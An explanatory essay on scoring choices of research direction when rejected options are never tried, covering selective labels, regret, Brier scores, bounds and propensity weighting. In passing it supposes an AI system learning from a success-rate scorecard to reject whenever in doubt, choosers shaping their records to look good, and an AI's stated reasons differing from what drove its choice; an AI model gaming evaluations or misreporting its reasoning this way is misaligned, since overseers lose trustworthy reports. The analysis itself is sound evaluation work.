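# Scoring Choices of Research Direction When the Rejected Options Are Never Tried

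## Why a record of successes does not show good research judgment

Research taste is skill at judging, before anyone knows the results, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A doctoral student uses it to pick a thesis topic, a funder to rank applications, and a laboratory head to decide what the group will work on next year. This definition is close to the one Kanke (2026) gave in *rTaste* for a test of AI research agents. Kanke traces the idea to Richard Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* (1986).

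Much of the explanation that Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, gave for why so few scientists do lasting work concerned their choice of problem. In his sense, an important problem needs "a reasonable attack" as well as large consequences. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on them because nobody had a reasonable attack. The great scientists he had watched kept 10 to 20 important problems in mind and dropped everything else when a new idea gave them a way to attack one. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extends research taste beyond the choice of problem to include judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

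Research judgment has become a practical concern because AI systems now carry out a good deal of research while people still mostly choose the goals. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. An agent can also propose far more candidates than its budget will cover, so progress depends on how it spends that budget, as *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone considering letting a machine make more of these choices will want to know whether it chooses well. The number of its past directions that worked out is weak evidence of this, as it is for a person.

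### Ten proposals, three attempts

Suppose a safety team at an AI company has ten proposals for the coming year but only enough staff and computing power for three. One proposal would train a detector on a model's internal activity to catch the model lying. Another would build realistic tests for sabotage, and a third would check whether a model's written reasoning matches what it then does. Each proposal is a research direction, meaning a line of work that is larger than a single experiment and could take weeks to years. The ten proposals form the choice set, meaning all the options the team has when it chooses.

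The team is the chooser, and whoever then does the work, whether engineers or AI agents, is the executor. The seven proposals the team turns down are untaken directions, as is any direction it starts and later abandons.

Y(d) is the result that direction d would have if somebody pursued it with a stated executor, budget and year. Statisticians call Y(d) a potential outcome because it has a value whether or not anyone pursues d. In the simplest version, Y(d) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Before the meeting, all ten potential outcomes, Y(1) to Y(10), are unknown. If the team picks proposals 2, 5 and 9, it will learn Y(2), Y(5) and Y(9), and the other seven will stay unknown.

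An evaluator who wants to grade a single pick would like to know its regret, which is the value of the best option in the choice set minus the value of the option chosen:

regret = max over all d of Y(d) − Y(chosen)

Regret is the value of the best option in the choice set minus the value of the option chosen. A record of successes gives only the second value. The same success could have low regret if the alternatives were poor, or high regret if one of them would have been worth ten times as much.

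The outcome of a research direction also depends on the conditions under which it is pursued. Hamming described a colleague, Bill Pfann, who came to him with a vague idea about zone melting and not much mathematics. Hamming took the problem home, showed Pfann how to run the computers and gave him machine time, and by Hamming's account Pfann ended up with all the prizes in his field. Nobody knows what the same direction would have produced without that help, so the prizes can't be counted as evidence of Pfann's taste without also crediting his taste with what the computing contributed.

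### The judge who detains

Researchers who study automated decisions say that data of this kind has selective labels. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction, and selective labels exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail, and the court can observe whether he comes back for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

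When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Some detained defendants would have returned, so detaining them was a mistake by the judge's own standard, but no one can identify those mistakes from the records. An evaluator also can't assume that the detained would have behaved like the released, because the judge released people who seemed likely to return, not a random sample of defendants.

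Agreement among judges makes the problem worse, because if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, no court has a label for that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes inferring the missing labels from the agreement itself. This is reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise, but whether it does is often what we want to find out. The same problem arises in research with the kinds of proposal that every funding panel rejects.

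Research choices are in some ways harder to score than a court's decisions about which defendants to release. A court sees thousands of roughly similar defendants, has two options for each, and could in principle release them all. A research team makes a few large choices a year among options that have little in common. Its proposals also compete for the same staff, so accepting one means rejecting another.

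The problem is worse when evaluating a new decision-maker. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve. If an AI system picks three of the safety team's ten old proposals, only the picks that the team also chose have outcomes to score, and those shared picks are little help in judging which of the two has better judgment. Comparing outcomes where they disagree would be more informative, but the proposals that the team turned down have none. The old records are therefore least useful for evaluating an AI system whose taste is quite different from that of its human predecessors, whether better or worse.

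Anthropic faced this problem when it compared choices made within single work sessions. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge had to estimate what the model's step would have led to, because the session had followed the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that it deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the 64% does not measure how often the model's judgment is better than the researchers' in general.

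### Two identical records

Two choosers can have the same record of successes even though one had far fewer good proposals to choose from. Suppose each chooser faces ten proposals and pursues three, two of which succeed. Suppose also that, if every proposal had been tried, 2 of the 10 would have succeeded in the first chooser's pool and 8 of the 10 in the second's. The difference between the pools can't be seen without the outcomes of the rejected proposals.

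| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed if tried | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pursued | 3 | 3 |
| Succeeded | 2 | 2 |
| Average successes from picking 3 at random | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least 2 successes from picking at random | 7% | 93% |
| Good directions left untaken | 0 | 6 |

Both choosers have a record of two successes out of three, but the first found every good direction available. The second did slightly worse than choosing at random would on average, and passed over six directions that would have worked.

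What separates them is the base rate, the share of all the options in the choice set that would succeed if tried. It is a weighted average of the success rate among the pursued directions and the success rate among the untaken ones. For the first pool it comes to 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.2, and for the second to 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.8. The first product is the same in both sums, and it is the only one that the record contains. With the record alone, the number of good directions in the pool could be anything from 2 to 9. Two successes beat the average of random picking if that number is 6 or less, and fall short of it if the number is 7 or more. An evaluator who cannot say on which side of that line the pool lies cannot say whether the chooser did better than chance. (Statistical methods can sometimes narrow the range, at the price of further assumptions.)

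Even with full knowledge of the pool, three picks are too few to show whether the first chooser has good judgment. Someone picking at random from such a pool would match the first chooser's perfect-looking result 7% of the time, or about one person in fifteen.

Hamming answered the suspicion of luck as most people would. He pointed out that Einstein did many different good things, as did Shannon, the founder of information theory, and asked, "Wasn't it a little too repetitive?" A long run of successes is harder to get by chance than a short one, but how much harder depends again on the base rate, and on how many people were trying. If a thousand scientists each choose five directions blindly in a field where one direction in five succeeds, about 58 of them will have three or more successes, and those are the people whose biographies get written. In a field where four directions in five succeed,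 about 940 of the thousand will have that record.

Hamming himself came close to raising the second worry. He and Shannon shared an office for a time, and while Shannon worked out information theory, Hamming worked out coding theory. He called the coincidence "suspicious" and said that it was in the atmosphere. A place with an unusual number of good directions open would produce such coincidences and make many of its researchers appear to have excellent taste. Hamming fairly asked in return why it was those two, out of everyone at Bell Laboratories, but taste was only one of the answers he gave. He also credited courage and drive, which would raise Y(d) for whatever direction a person chose. Repeated success is therefore decent evidence that a person is good at something in research, but weaker evidence that they are good at choosing directions.

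He also acknowledged a related weakness in his evidence on whether the effort to do great work was worth it. He had asked only people who had done great work, which he called "a biased sample."

### Errors that leave no trace

A chooser who pursues a bad direction fails visibly after spending months and money on it, but rejecting a good direction leaves no sign of the mistake. Hamming told a story about his own misjudgment that illustrates this, although it concerns a person rather than a proposal. He met a colleague named Clogston, thought little of him, and would have fired him, but J. R. Pierce kept him on. Clogston went on to invent the Clogston cable and then had a steady stream of good ideas. If Hamming had been in charge, Bell Laboratories would have lost the cable and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

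The asymmetry has consequences for what a chooser learns. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, sets it out in a model that covers lending, bail and hiring. Options arrive one at a time. The chooser accepts (t = 1) or rejects (t = 0), an accepted option succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), and the chooser earns

t × (y − c)

where c, a number between 0 and 1, is the success rate at which accepting breaks even. An accepted success therefore earns 1 − c and an accepted failure loses c. A rejection earns 0, whatever the option would have done. The true cost of a rejection is, in Wei's word, "unknowable", because it depends on an outcome that nobody observes, and so it enters the sum as zero.

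The chooser estimates the success rate by dividing successes by attempts, after adding a few imaginary attempts to represent its initial belief. Rejecting a direction does not change the estimate. Suppose a chooser starts with a belief worth one success in two attempts, breaks even at c = 0.45, and considers only the next payoff. If it tries a new kind of direction once and fails, its estimate drops from 1/2 to 1/3, which is below 0.45, so it never tries that kind again. If 60% of such directions would succeed, there is a 40% chance that this happens on the first attempt. The chooser then holds the wrong belief permanently, because only another attempt could correct it.

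Wei proves that a chooser that gives some weight to later rewards should be lenient at first, accepting options that look slightly unprofitable in order to learn from them, and should become stricter as outcomes accumulate. This patience helps, but the chooser will still sometimes stop accepting options for good while it is wrong. The best policy keeps some chance of accepting in every state of belief only when the goal is the average reward over an unlimited future, with later rewards counting as much as early ones. The model treats all options as interchangeable, which research directions are not. Its exact thresholds therefore do not carry over to research, but the incentive does.

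Research institutions can make that incentive stronger by grading people on the share of their projects that succeed. A safe extension of last year's work might have a 95% chance of success and a value of 1, while an ambitious direction has a 50% chance and a value of 10. Someone who pursues only the safe project has an expected success rate of 95% and an expected value of 0.95. Pursuing both raises the expected value to 5.95 but lowers the expected success rate to 72.5%, which looks worse on a scorecard that counts visible failures. A person or an AI system that learns from such a scorecard will learn to propose little, prefer near-certain projects, and reject when in doubt, because a rejection never counts against them. Hamming thought that the average scientist did "routine safe work almost all the time" and so produced little.

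### Late outcomes and outcomes that never come

People who evaluate research often complain that results take years to arrive, which is a real but separate problem. If the safety team pursues the lie detector and its worth becomes clear only in 2030, an evaluator can wait until then, or can use early signs in the meantime and check in 2030 whether they were reliable. Waiting another decade would not have helped in the example of the two pools, because all six results were already in.

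Nobody will ever know what the team would have found if it had pursued the seven rejected proposals when it turned them down. Somebody may take up one of them later. If the sabotage tests are run in 2028, for example, the project will have stronger models, different staff and two more years of other people's findings to build on. Its result may be a fair guide to what the team passed over, but it will still be the result of a different project.

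Hamming repeated a story of this sort, which he said he could not vouch for. A friend from Los Alamos told him that physicists at Berkeley had gathered data but had not analysed it because they were busy building more equipment. The friend said they would have found nuclear fission if they had analysed the data. They learned what they had missed because experimenters in Europe found it first.

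## What to record before the choice is made

To judge whether the Berkeley physicists chose badly, an evaluator would need to know what they thought their unanalysed data might contain and what they expected from the new equipment. Asking them afterwards would not be enough, because people who know how something turned out tend to overstate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). Researchers therefore have to write down their expectations before they choose.

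The record should have an entry for every option in the choice set, including the ones nobody expects to pick. The safety team would write ten entries like this one:

| Field | Entry for proposal 2, the lie detector |
|---|---|
| Rank among the ten | 1 |
| Probability of success | 0.8 |
| Value if it succeeds | 4, where an ordinary good project is worth 1 |
| Measure of success | Catches 80% of lies in a test set kept out of training, and flags at most 1% of honest answers |
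| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Executor and budget | Two named engineers, 18 person-months, a fixed allowance of computing time |
| Reasons | A small version worked; the main doubt is whether it catches unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| What a failure would show | That the signal does not carry over to unfamiliar lies, in which case the team cancels the monitoring project that depends on it |

The measure has to be specific enough that two people who disagree about the project would still agree on whether it succeeded. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a guide to drawing causal conclusions from real-world data, gives "well-being" as an example of a vague outcome. Its example of a clear one is a score on a named distress questionnaire one year after the intervention. "A better understanding of deception" is vague in the same way as "well-being".

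A full ranking of the proposals takes longer to write than a list of the three winners, but it makes later evidence usable. Ten proposals form 45 pairs, and the three pursued directions can settle at most 3 of them, all between proposals the team accepted. If another laboratory later tries a rejected proposal, the team can check three more pairs, each comparing that proposal with an accepted one. These comparisons test the team's choice of which proposals to accept.

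### Under what conditions?

The record includes the executor, budget and deadline because Y(d) has no definite value without them. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with surgery. Two trials enrol identical patients and follow the same written protocol, which does not specify who operates on whom. In one trial, the experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients go to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. The protocol alone therefore does not determine the death rate. In the same way, the sabotage tests that the safety team turned down have no definite result until somebody specifies who would have built them.

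The description should also include the work of other groups. Another laboratory could release a tool in March that makes a direction much easier, or a paper that makes it redundant. A usable version of the question is "What would the sabotage tests have produced if these two engineers had spent 18 person-months on them from January 2027, and other laboratories had done what they actually did?"

Some variation in results remains even when the description is tight. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) examines automated research systems, which often judge an idea by the one program that implements it. In a typical case from its experiments, twelve programs written to the same specification scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a difference of two items. Even that small difference could reverse the order of two ideas that are close in quality. A year-long direction leaves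 far more decisions to the executor than one program does, so an evaluator should expect a wider spread.

Nobody can specify every condition. *Causal Inference* points out that a study of running need not state whether people circle the park clockwise, because experts agree that direction makes no difference, though they could be wrong. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that the demand for well-specified interventions goes too far. Taken strictly, that demand would stop epidemiologists from studying obesity as a cause of death, since people can lose weight in many ways with different effects. The objection has some force for research too, because "was this field neglected?" is a sensible question even if nobody can say who would have done the work. But an evaluator who wants to give one chooser a numerical score has to specify the conditions at least roughly.

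The time period can matter more than any other condition. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers worked out backpropagation, the standard method of training them, in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988, but deep networks took off only after researchers began using graphics chips (GPUs) for machine learning in the 2000s. GPUs do many simple calculations at once. One well-known image recognition experiment used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

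A funder who rejected neural networks in 1990 may have been right about what they would deliver by 1995 and badly wrong about 2015. An evaluator can score that judgment only if the record includes a deadline.

Hooker sees the same risk in more recent work. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, depend on operations that run poorly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips tuned to transformers, the dominant design for language models, may leave text diffusion neglected even if it would be better in the long run. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her historical cases are also ideas that eventually succeeded, and people don't write this kind of history about ideas that would have failed on any machine. The hardware lottery is therefore a good reason to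 date every verdict, but it is only weak evidence that a particular rejected direction was good.

### Three scores

Suppose the team pursues proposals 2, 5 and 9, in that order of rank, and by the deadline only the lie detector has worked. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better:

| Proposal | Stated probability | Result | Squared difference |
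|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (lie detector) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The mean is 0.49 / 3 = 0.163. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a direction's true chance of success is q and the chooser states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The second term does not depend on the forecast at all. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for a direction with a 95% chance of success, so a chooser who pursues only near-certain projects will get a low Brier score without any special skill. Evaluators should compare the score with what a plain forecast of the base rate would have earned on the same directions.

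An evaluator can compute the Brier score from the pursued directions alone, but it then covers only the forecasts for those directions. Suppose the team gave each of the seven rejected proposals a 0.2 probability of working. The Brier score over all ten proposals is 0.077 if none of the seven would have worked and 0.497 if all of them would have. The outcomes of the three pursued directions are consistent with either figure.

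Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the higher-ranked option did better. The team ranked the lie detector above both failures, and the two failures tie, so that pair isn't counted. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, from two comparisons. This score also doesn't require outcomes for untried directions if the evaluator compares only pursued ones, but then it can't detect a good proposal that the team ranked eighth and didn't pursue.

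Calculating regret does require the outcomes of the rejected proposals. Because the team had room for three proposals, regret here is the value of the best possible three minus the value of the three it chose. The lie detector delivered 4 and the other two chosen proposals delivered nothing. If every rejected proposal would have failed, regret is zero. If proposal 7 would have worked and been worth 20, the best three would have delivered 24 and regret is 20. The Brier score on the pursued directions is 0.163 in both cases.

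The evaluator can compute the Brier score and pairwise accuracy now and recompute them as outcomes for rejected proposals become known. The evaluator can give regret only as a range until someone has tried the serious alternatives or made a defensible estimate of their outcomes.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Regret would be an imperfect measure even if every outcome were known, because a chooser who took a sensible gamble and lost would still show high regret.

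In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people allow for this. One case was a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die in surgery. If a death in surgery counts as zero further years, he would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had the same facts about the risk both times. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

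The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated its result in a preregistered study of 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey also found that people judging monetary gambles rated the thinking behind a choice as better when the option not chosen turned out poorly. Evaluators who learn how a rejected research direction turned out are likely to do the same, so they should grade the chooser's reasoning before they see the result.

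Evaluators can still use outcomes. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the evaluator lacks some of what the chooser knew. The record shrinks that gap by preserving the chooser's reasons and probabilities. The students in their experiments were told to take the 8% as given, but the team's 0.8 is its own estimate and part of what the evaluator is grading. One failure at 0.8 is weak evidence against the estimate. An accurate forecaster who gave each of five independent directions a 0.8 chance would see all five fail about once in 3,000 times.

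A failed direction may also have been worth trying for what it taught. Suppose the team plans a six-month monitoring project that is useless unless a certain signal exists, and a one-month attempt to find the signal has a 30% chance of succeeding. A failure would save the team six months, so the attempt takes one month and saves 4.2 on average. This holds only if a failure shows that the signal is absent rather than that the engineers made a mistake. Informative failures aren't rare. In the experiment by Kanke, reviewers judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their own thresholds. Since anyone can claim afterwards to have learned a lot, the team should write down in advance what a failure would show and which plan it would change.

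### Scoring the choice without its outcome

If outcomes are scarce and partly due to luck, an evaluator could grade the choices without them. Helzner (2026) argues for this in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* because experts disagree about which choice was correct, an answer key is expensive to build, and a key based on outcomes rewards luck. The evaluator can still check whether the choices are consistent with one another under a stated standard. Helzner uses expected utility, under which a chooser should pick the option with the highest average value, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities.

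The record allows a crude version of this check. The lie detector has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the team gave proposal 7 a probability of 0.2 and a value of 20, its expected value was 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the two cost the same, a team that ranked the lie detector first and rejected proposal 7 either made a mistake or had a reason it did not write down, and the evaluator can ask about it that same afternoon.

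Helzner's own measure is graded. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × expected utility), and estimates α from many choices. At α = 0 the chooser picks at random. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, the chooser takes the better one 73% of the time at α = 10 and over 99% of the time at α = 50. Helzner tried this on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a set of gambles, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from about 110 to about 52 as he turned up the setting that makes its output more random, as it should if the measure works. He found no clear trend for Claude, but on the second task, sorting insurance claims, his study was too small to detect an effect the size of GPT-4o's.

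*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) applied a simpler consistency test to research directions. The test used 80 pairs built from 19 machine-learning papers. Each pair contained a next step recommended in one of the papers and a plausible alternative taken from a similar paper. Eight models chose between them twice, with the order swapped. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for random picking. If a choice depends on the order of the proposals, it reflects little judgment about that pair, and we can detect this without knowing how either direction would turn out.

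A model can choose consistently and still choose badly. One that always preferred the direction with the shorter title would pass the swap test perfectly. The models in this test also settled firmly on the direction that the authors had not recommended in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and the data don't show whether the models or the authors were right. In a small pilot, human participants agreed with the authors in only 58 of 95 answers. Helzner's measure has the same limit, since a chooser can act on absurd beliefs with complete consistency. He also warns that α depends on the statistical model used to estimate it and cannot be used to rank two systems by how rational they are in general.

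Grading the written reasons measures judgment more directly, because a reader can check whether the team considered the obvious objection or misread an earlier result. But a persuasive writer can give convincing reasons for a bad choice, and the reasons an AI system gives may not be the ones that drove its choice. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are most useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Checking consistency and reasoning is therefore useful for finding bad choosers early, but only outcomes can show whether a consistent and articulate chooser is also right about the world.

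### How records go wrong

Even a careful score is worthless if the chooser can shape the record, most easily by leaving options out. The chooser in the earlier example pursued three of ten proposals, had two successes and passed over six good directions. If the list omits those six, four proposals remain, two of them good. Picking three of the four at random gives 1.5 successes on average, so a chooser who did worse than chance appears to have beaten it. Padding the list with hopeless proposals has a similar effect. The remedy is to have someone else collect the proposals, including those that people dropped before the meeting.

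A team that defines success after seeing its results can choose a measure that makes its decision look good. If each of five possible measures has an independent 20% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 67%. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that machine-learning methods often appear superior because of the tests on which researchers compare them. It also describes how a method that gains recognition attracts more tuning and follow-up work, which improves its results further, so even an honest later comparison can favour whichever method people happened to back.

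A team can also fix its measure in advance but set the threshold so low that success is nearly certain. The threshold matters even when nobody is gaming it. Kanke reports four similar experiments that all supported the same hypothesis. Three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking for a probability at several thresholds. For the lie detector, the team would state its chances of catching at least 60%, 80% and 95% of lies, and an easy target would show up as a probability close to 1.

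## Correcting the record of past choices with statistics

An organisation that has kept such records for some years may want to see what it can learn from them about its choosers before it pays for new experiments. Several statistical methods can help, but a more precise answer requires stronger assumptions about the directions nobody tried. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) describes how the rewards for strong, novel findings tempt researchers to adopt assumptions "far stronger than they can persuasively defend". *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the answer.

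### Worst-case bounds

As the comparison of two identical records showed, the chooser who pursued three of ten proposals and had two successes could have had anywhere from two to nine good proposals in the pool. The base rate is 20% if none of the seven untried proposals would have worked and 90% if all of them would have. The chooser's success rate was 67%, so their edge over random picking is between −23 and +47 percentage points. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) credits this reasoning to a 1990 paper by the same economist.

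The range for the base rate is 70 points wide because 70% of the outcomes are missing. A longer record would not narrow it. With 1,000 proposals, 300 pursued and 200 successes, the range would still run from 20% to 90%. Manski distinguishes such problems, which persist however large the sample, from sampling error.

Without further assumptions, these bounds can never show that a chooser beats chance. The edge can be rewritten as

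edge = share untaken × (success rate of the pursued − u)

where u is the success rate that the untaken directions would have had. If some pursued directions succeeded and others failed, u could lie on either side of their success rate, so the edge could be positive or negative. Even a perfect record is compatible with an edge of zero, because everything in the pool might have worked. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned them because the results were often so conservative.

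The bounds become more useful once the evaluator knows something about the rejected proposals. Suppose independent reviewers agree that three of the seven could not have worked, perhaps because they needed data that did not exist. The base rate is then at most 60%, and the edge is between +7 and +47 points. The conclusion that the chooser beat chance now depends on one claim about three proposals. A sceptic can check that claim, and should also check that nobody added those three to pad the list.

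An evaluator can also work backwards from a conclusion to the assumption it needs. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how far the outcomes of selected and unselected cases may differ, and find the "breakdown" level at which a finding disappears. They applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored lenders' and applicants' private information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes, and they calculated how much private information would erase that difference. For our chooser, the claim "at least 20 points better than chance" holds only if no more than two of the seven untaken directions would have worked. People who know the field can debate how likely that is.

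An evaluator who assumes that the rejected proposals were no better than the accepted ones rules out a negative edge, but also assumes the answer to the question under study.

### Inverse propensity weighting

A proposal's propensity is the probability that it was going to be pursued. If some unpromising-looking proposals had a small chance of being run, and a few of them did run, those few can stand in for the rest. Suppose a funder has a record of 200 proposals:

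| | Favoured | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Run | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Weight on each success | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 | |
| Estimated successes if all had run | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The raw success rate is 48%, but it comes almost entirely from the favoured group. Weighting each success by one over its propensity gives an estimated 80 successes among the 200 proposals, or 40%. The funder's edge over random picking is therefore 8 points. Worst-case bounds on the same record would allow an edge anywhere from −26 to +24 points.

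To see why the weights work, let D be 1 if a proposal ran and 0 if it did not, let p be its propensity, and let Y be its potential outcome. The estimate is

base rate = (1/n) × sum of (D × Y / p)

If the funder repeated the same choice many times, D would equal 1 in a fraction p of those repetitions. The average of D/p would then be p × (1/p) = 1, so each proposal contributes Y to the sum on average, even though it contributes nothing when it does not run.

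This holds only on average. In the actual record, one more success among the ten unfavoured proposals would add ten to the estimated total and raise the base rate from 40% to 45%. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That uncertainty alone puts the overall base rate between about 28% and 58%, so we can't tell whether the funder's 48% is better or worse than chance. Research teams are also unlikely to have a record this large. A safety team that pursues three directions a year would need more than thirty years to collect 100 outcomes, and its last proposals would have little in common with its first.

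An evaluator can use the same weights to estimate how a different chooser would have done, which statisticians call off-policy evaluation. As Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, explain, each outcome is multiplied by the new chooser's probability of taking that option and divided by the old chooser's. Suppose an AI system would have run 10 of the favoured proposals and 90 of the others, picking at random within each group. Its estimated number of successes is

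45 × 0.1/0.9 + 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 5 + 27 = 32

compared with the funder's 48. The AI system looks much worse, but 27 of its 32 estimated successes come from three real ones.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Unless the funder used a lottery, there is usually no record of each proposal's chance of being run (its propensity), so the evaluator has to estimate it from which proposals ran. For example, if 90 of the 100 favoured proposals ran, the evaluator might give each of them a propensity of 0.9. This approach treats the ten unfavoured proposals that ran as typical of their group, although somebody presumably had a reason for picking them.

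Suppose a programme officer chose the ten unfavoured proposals because they showed promise that no form recorded, and only 10% of the 90 left behind would have succeeded. The unfavoured group then contained 3 + 9 = 12 good proposals instead of 30. The true base rate was 62 in 200, or 31%, and the funder's edge was 17 points. Weighting put the edge at 8 points, about half its true size. If the officer instead picked the ten as favours to friends and the others were better, weighting overstates the edge.

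Weighting assumes that choices among proposals that look alike in the record were as good as random. This is a serious flaw in a method for measuring research taste, because a chooser with good taste can tell such proposals apart. The written reasons and probabilities described in the previous section help by recording some of that judgment, but choosers don't write down everything they notice.

Doctors face a similar problem in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that these decisions depend on the same kind of prognosis that a predictive model is supposed to improve, and perhaps also on things staff notice at the bedside but don't record. It concludes that the assumptions needed to infer the missing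 outcomes are hard to justify.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, tested inverse propensity weights on 10,459 home loans whose repayment was on record. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable that was related to repayment but missing from the data. Models trained with the weights were about as accurate as models trained on the visible outcomes with no correction.

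Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a prediction m of each proposal's outcome. It averages m + (D/p) × (Y − m) over all the proposals, so the untried ones contribute their predictions and the tried ones also correct for prediction errors. It gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose the evaluator wrongly sets the unfavoured group's propensity at 0.2. Plain weighting then estimates 3/0.2 = 15 successes in that group, but with a correct prediction of 30% the doubly robust estimate is 30 + (3 − 3)/0.2 = 30. If the propensity is right but the prediction is wrongly set at 20%, the estimate is 20 + (3 − 2)/0.1 = 30. The method does not solve the problem of unrecorded reasons. A prediction learned from the officer's ten hand-picked proposals would be 30% for the whole group, so the predictions and the propensities would both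 be wrong.

### Directions that never had a chance

The weights fail when a propensity is zero, because they require overlap, which means that every kind of option had some chance of being pursued. If a committee ranks ten proposals and always pursues the top three, those three have a propensity of 1 and the other seven have a propensity of 0. The record then contains nothing that could stand in for the seven, and the evaluator again knows only that the base rate is between 20% and 90%. Research choices do have some randomness, such as when a new hire falls through or a critic misses the meeting, but these accidents mostly affect proposals near the cut-off.

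*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections can fail even if the data include everything that influenced the choice. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, attribute this failure to the unanimous rejections described earlier, which happen easily when experts feel sure about a kind of case.

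Retraining on accepted cases can strengthen a wrong belief about rejected options, whereas in Wei's model such a belief only persisted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every case would succeed but a fixed cut-off rejects 90% of them. The example uses a simple model that can raise its score for the accepted type only by lowering its score for the rejected type. Retraining on the visible successes therefore pushes the predicted chance of success for rejected cases as low as the model's settings allow. Real models are more flexible, but flexibility doesn't supply the missing outcomes of rejected cases.

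Khan and colleagues propose using weights where there is overlap and bounds where there is none. Suppose the funder also received 50 proposals of a kind it never runs. The other 200 still contribute an estimated 80 successes, and the 50 contribute between 0 and 50. The base rate is therefore between 80/250 = 32% and 130/250 = 52%. The funder's 48% falls inside that range, so its 8-point advantage is no longer certain.

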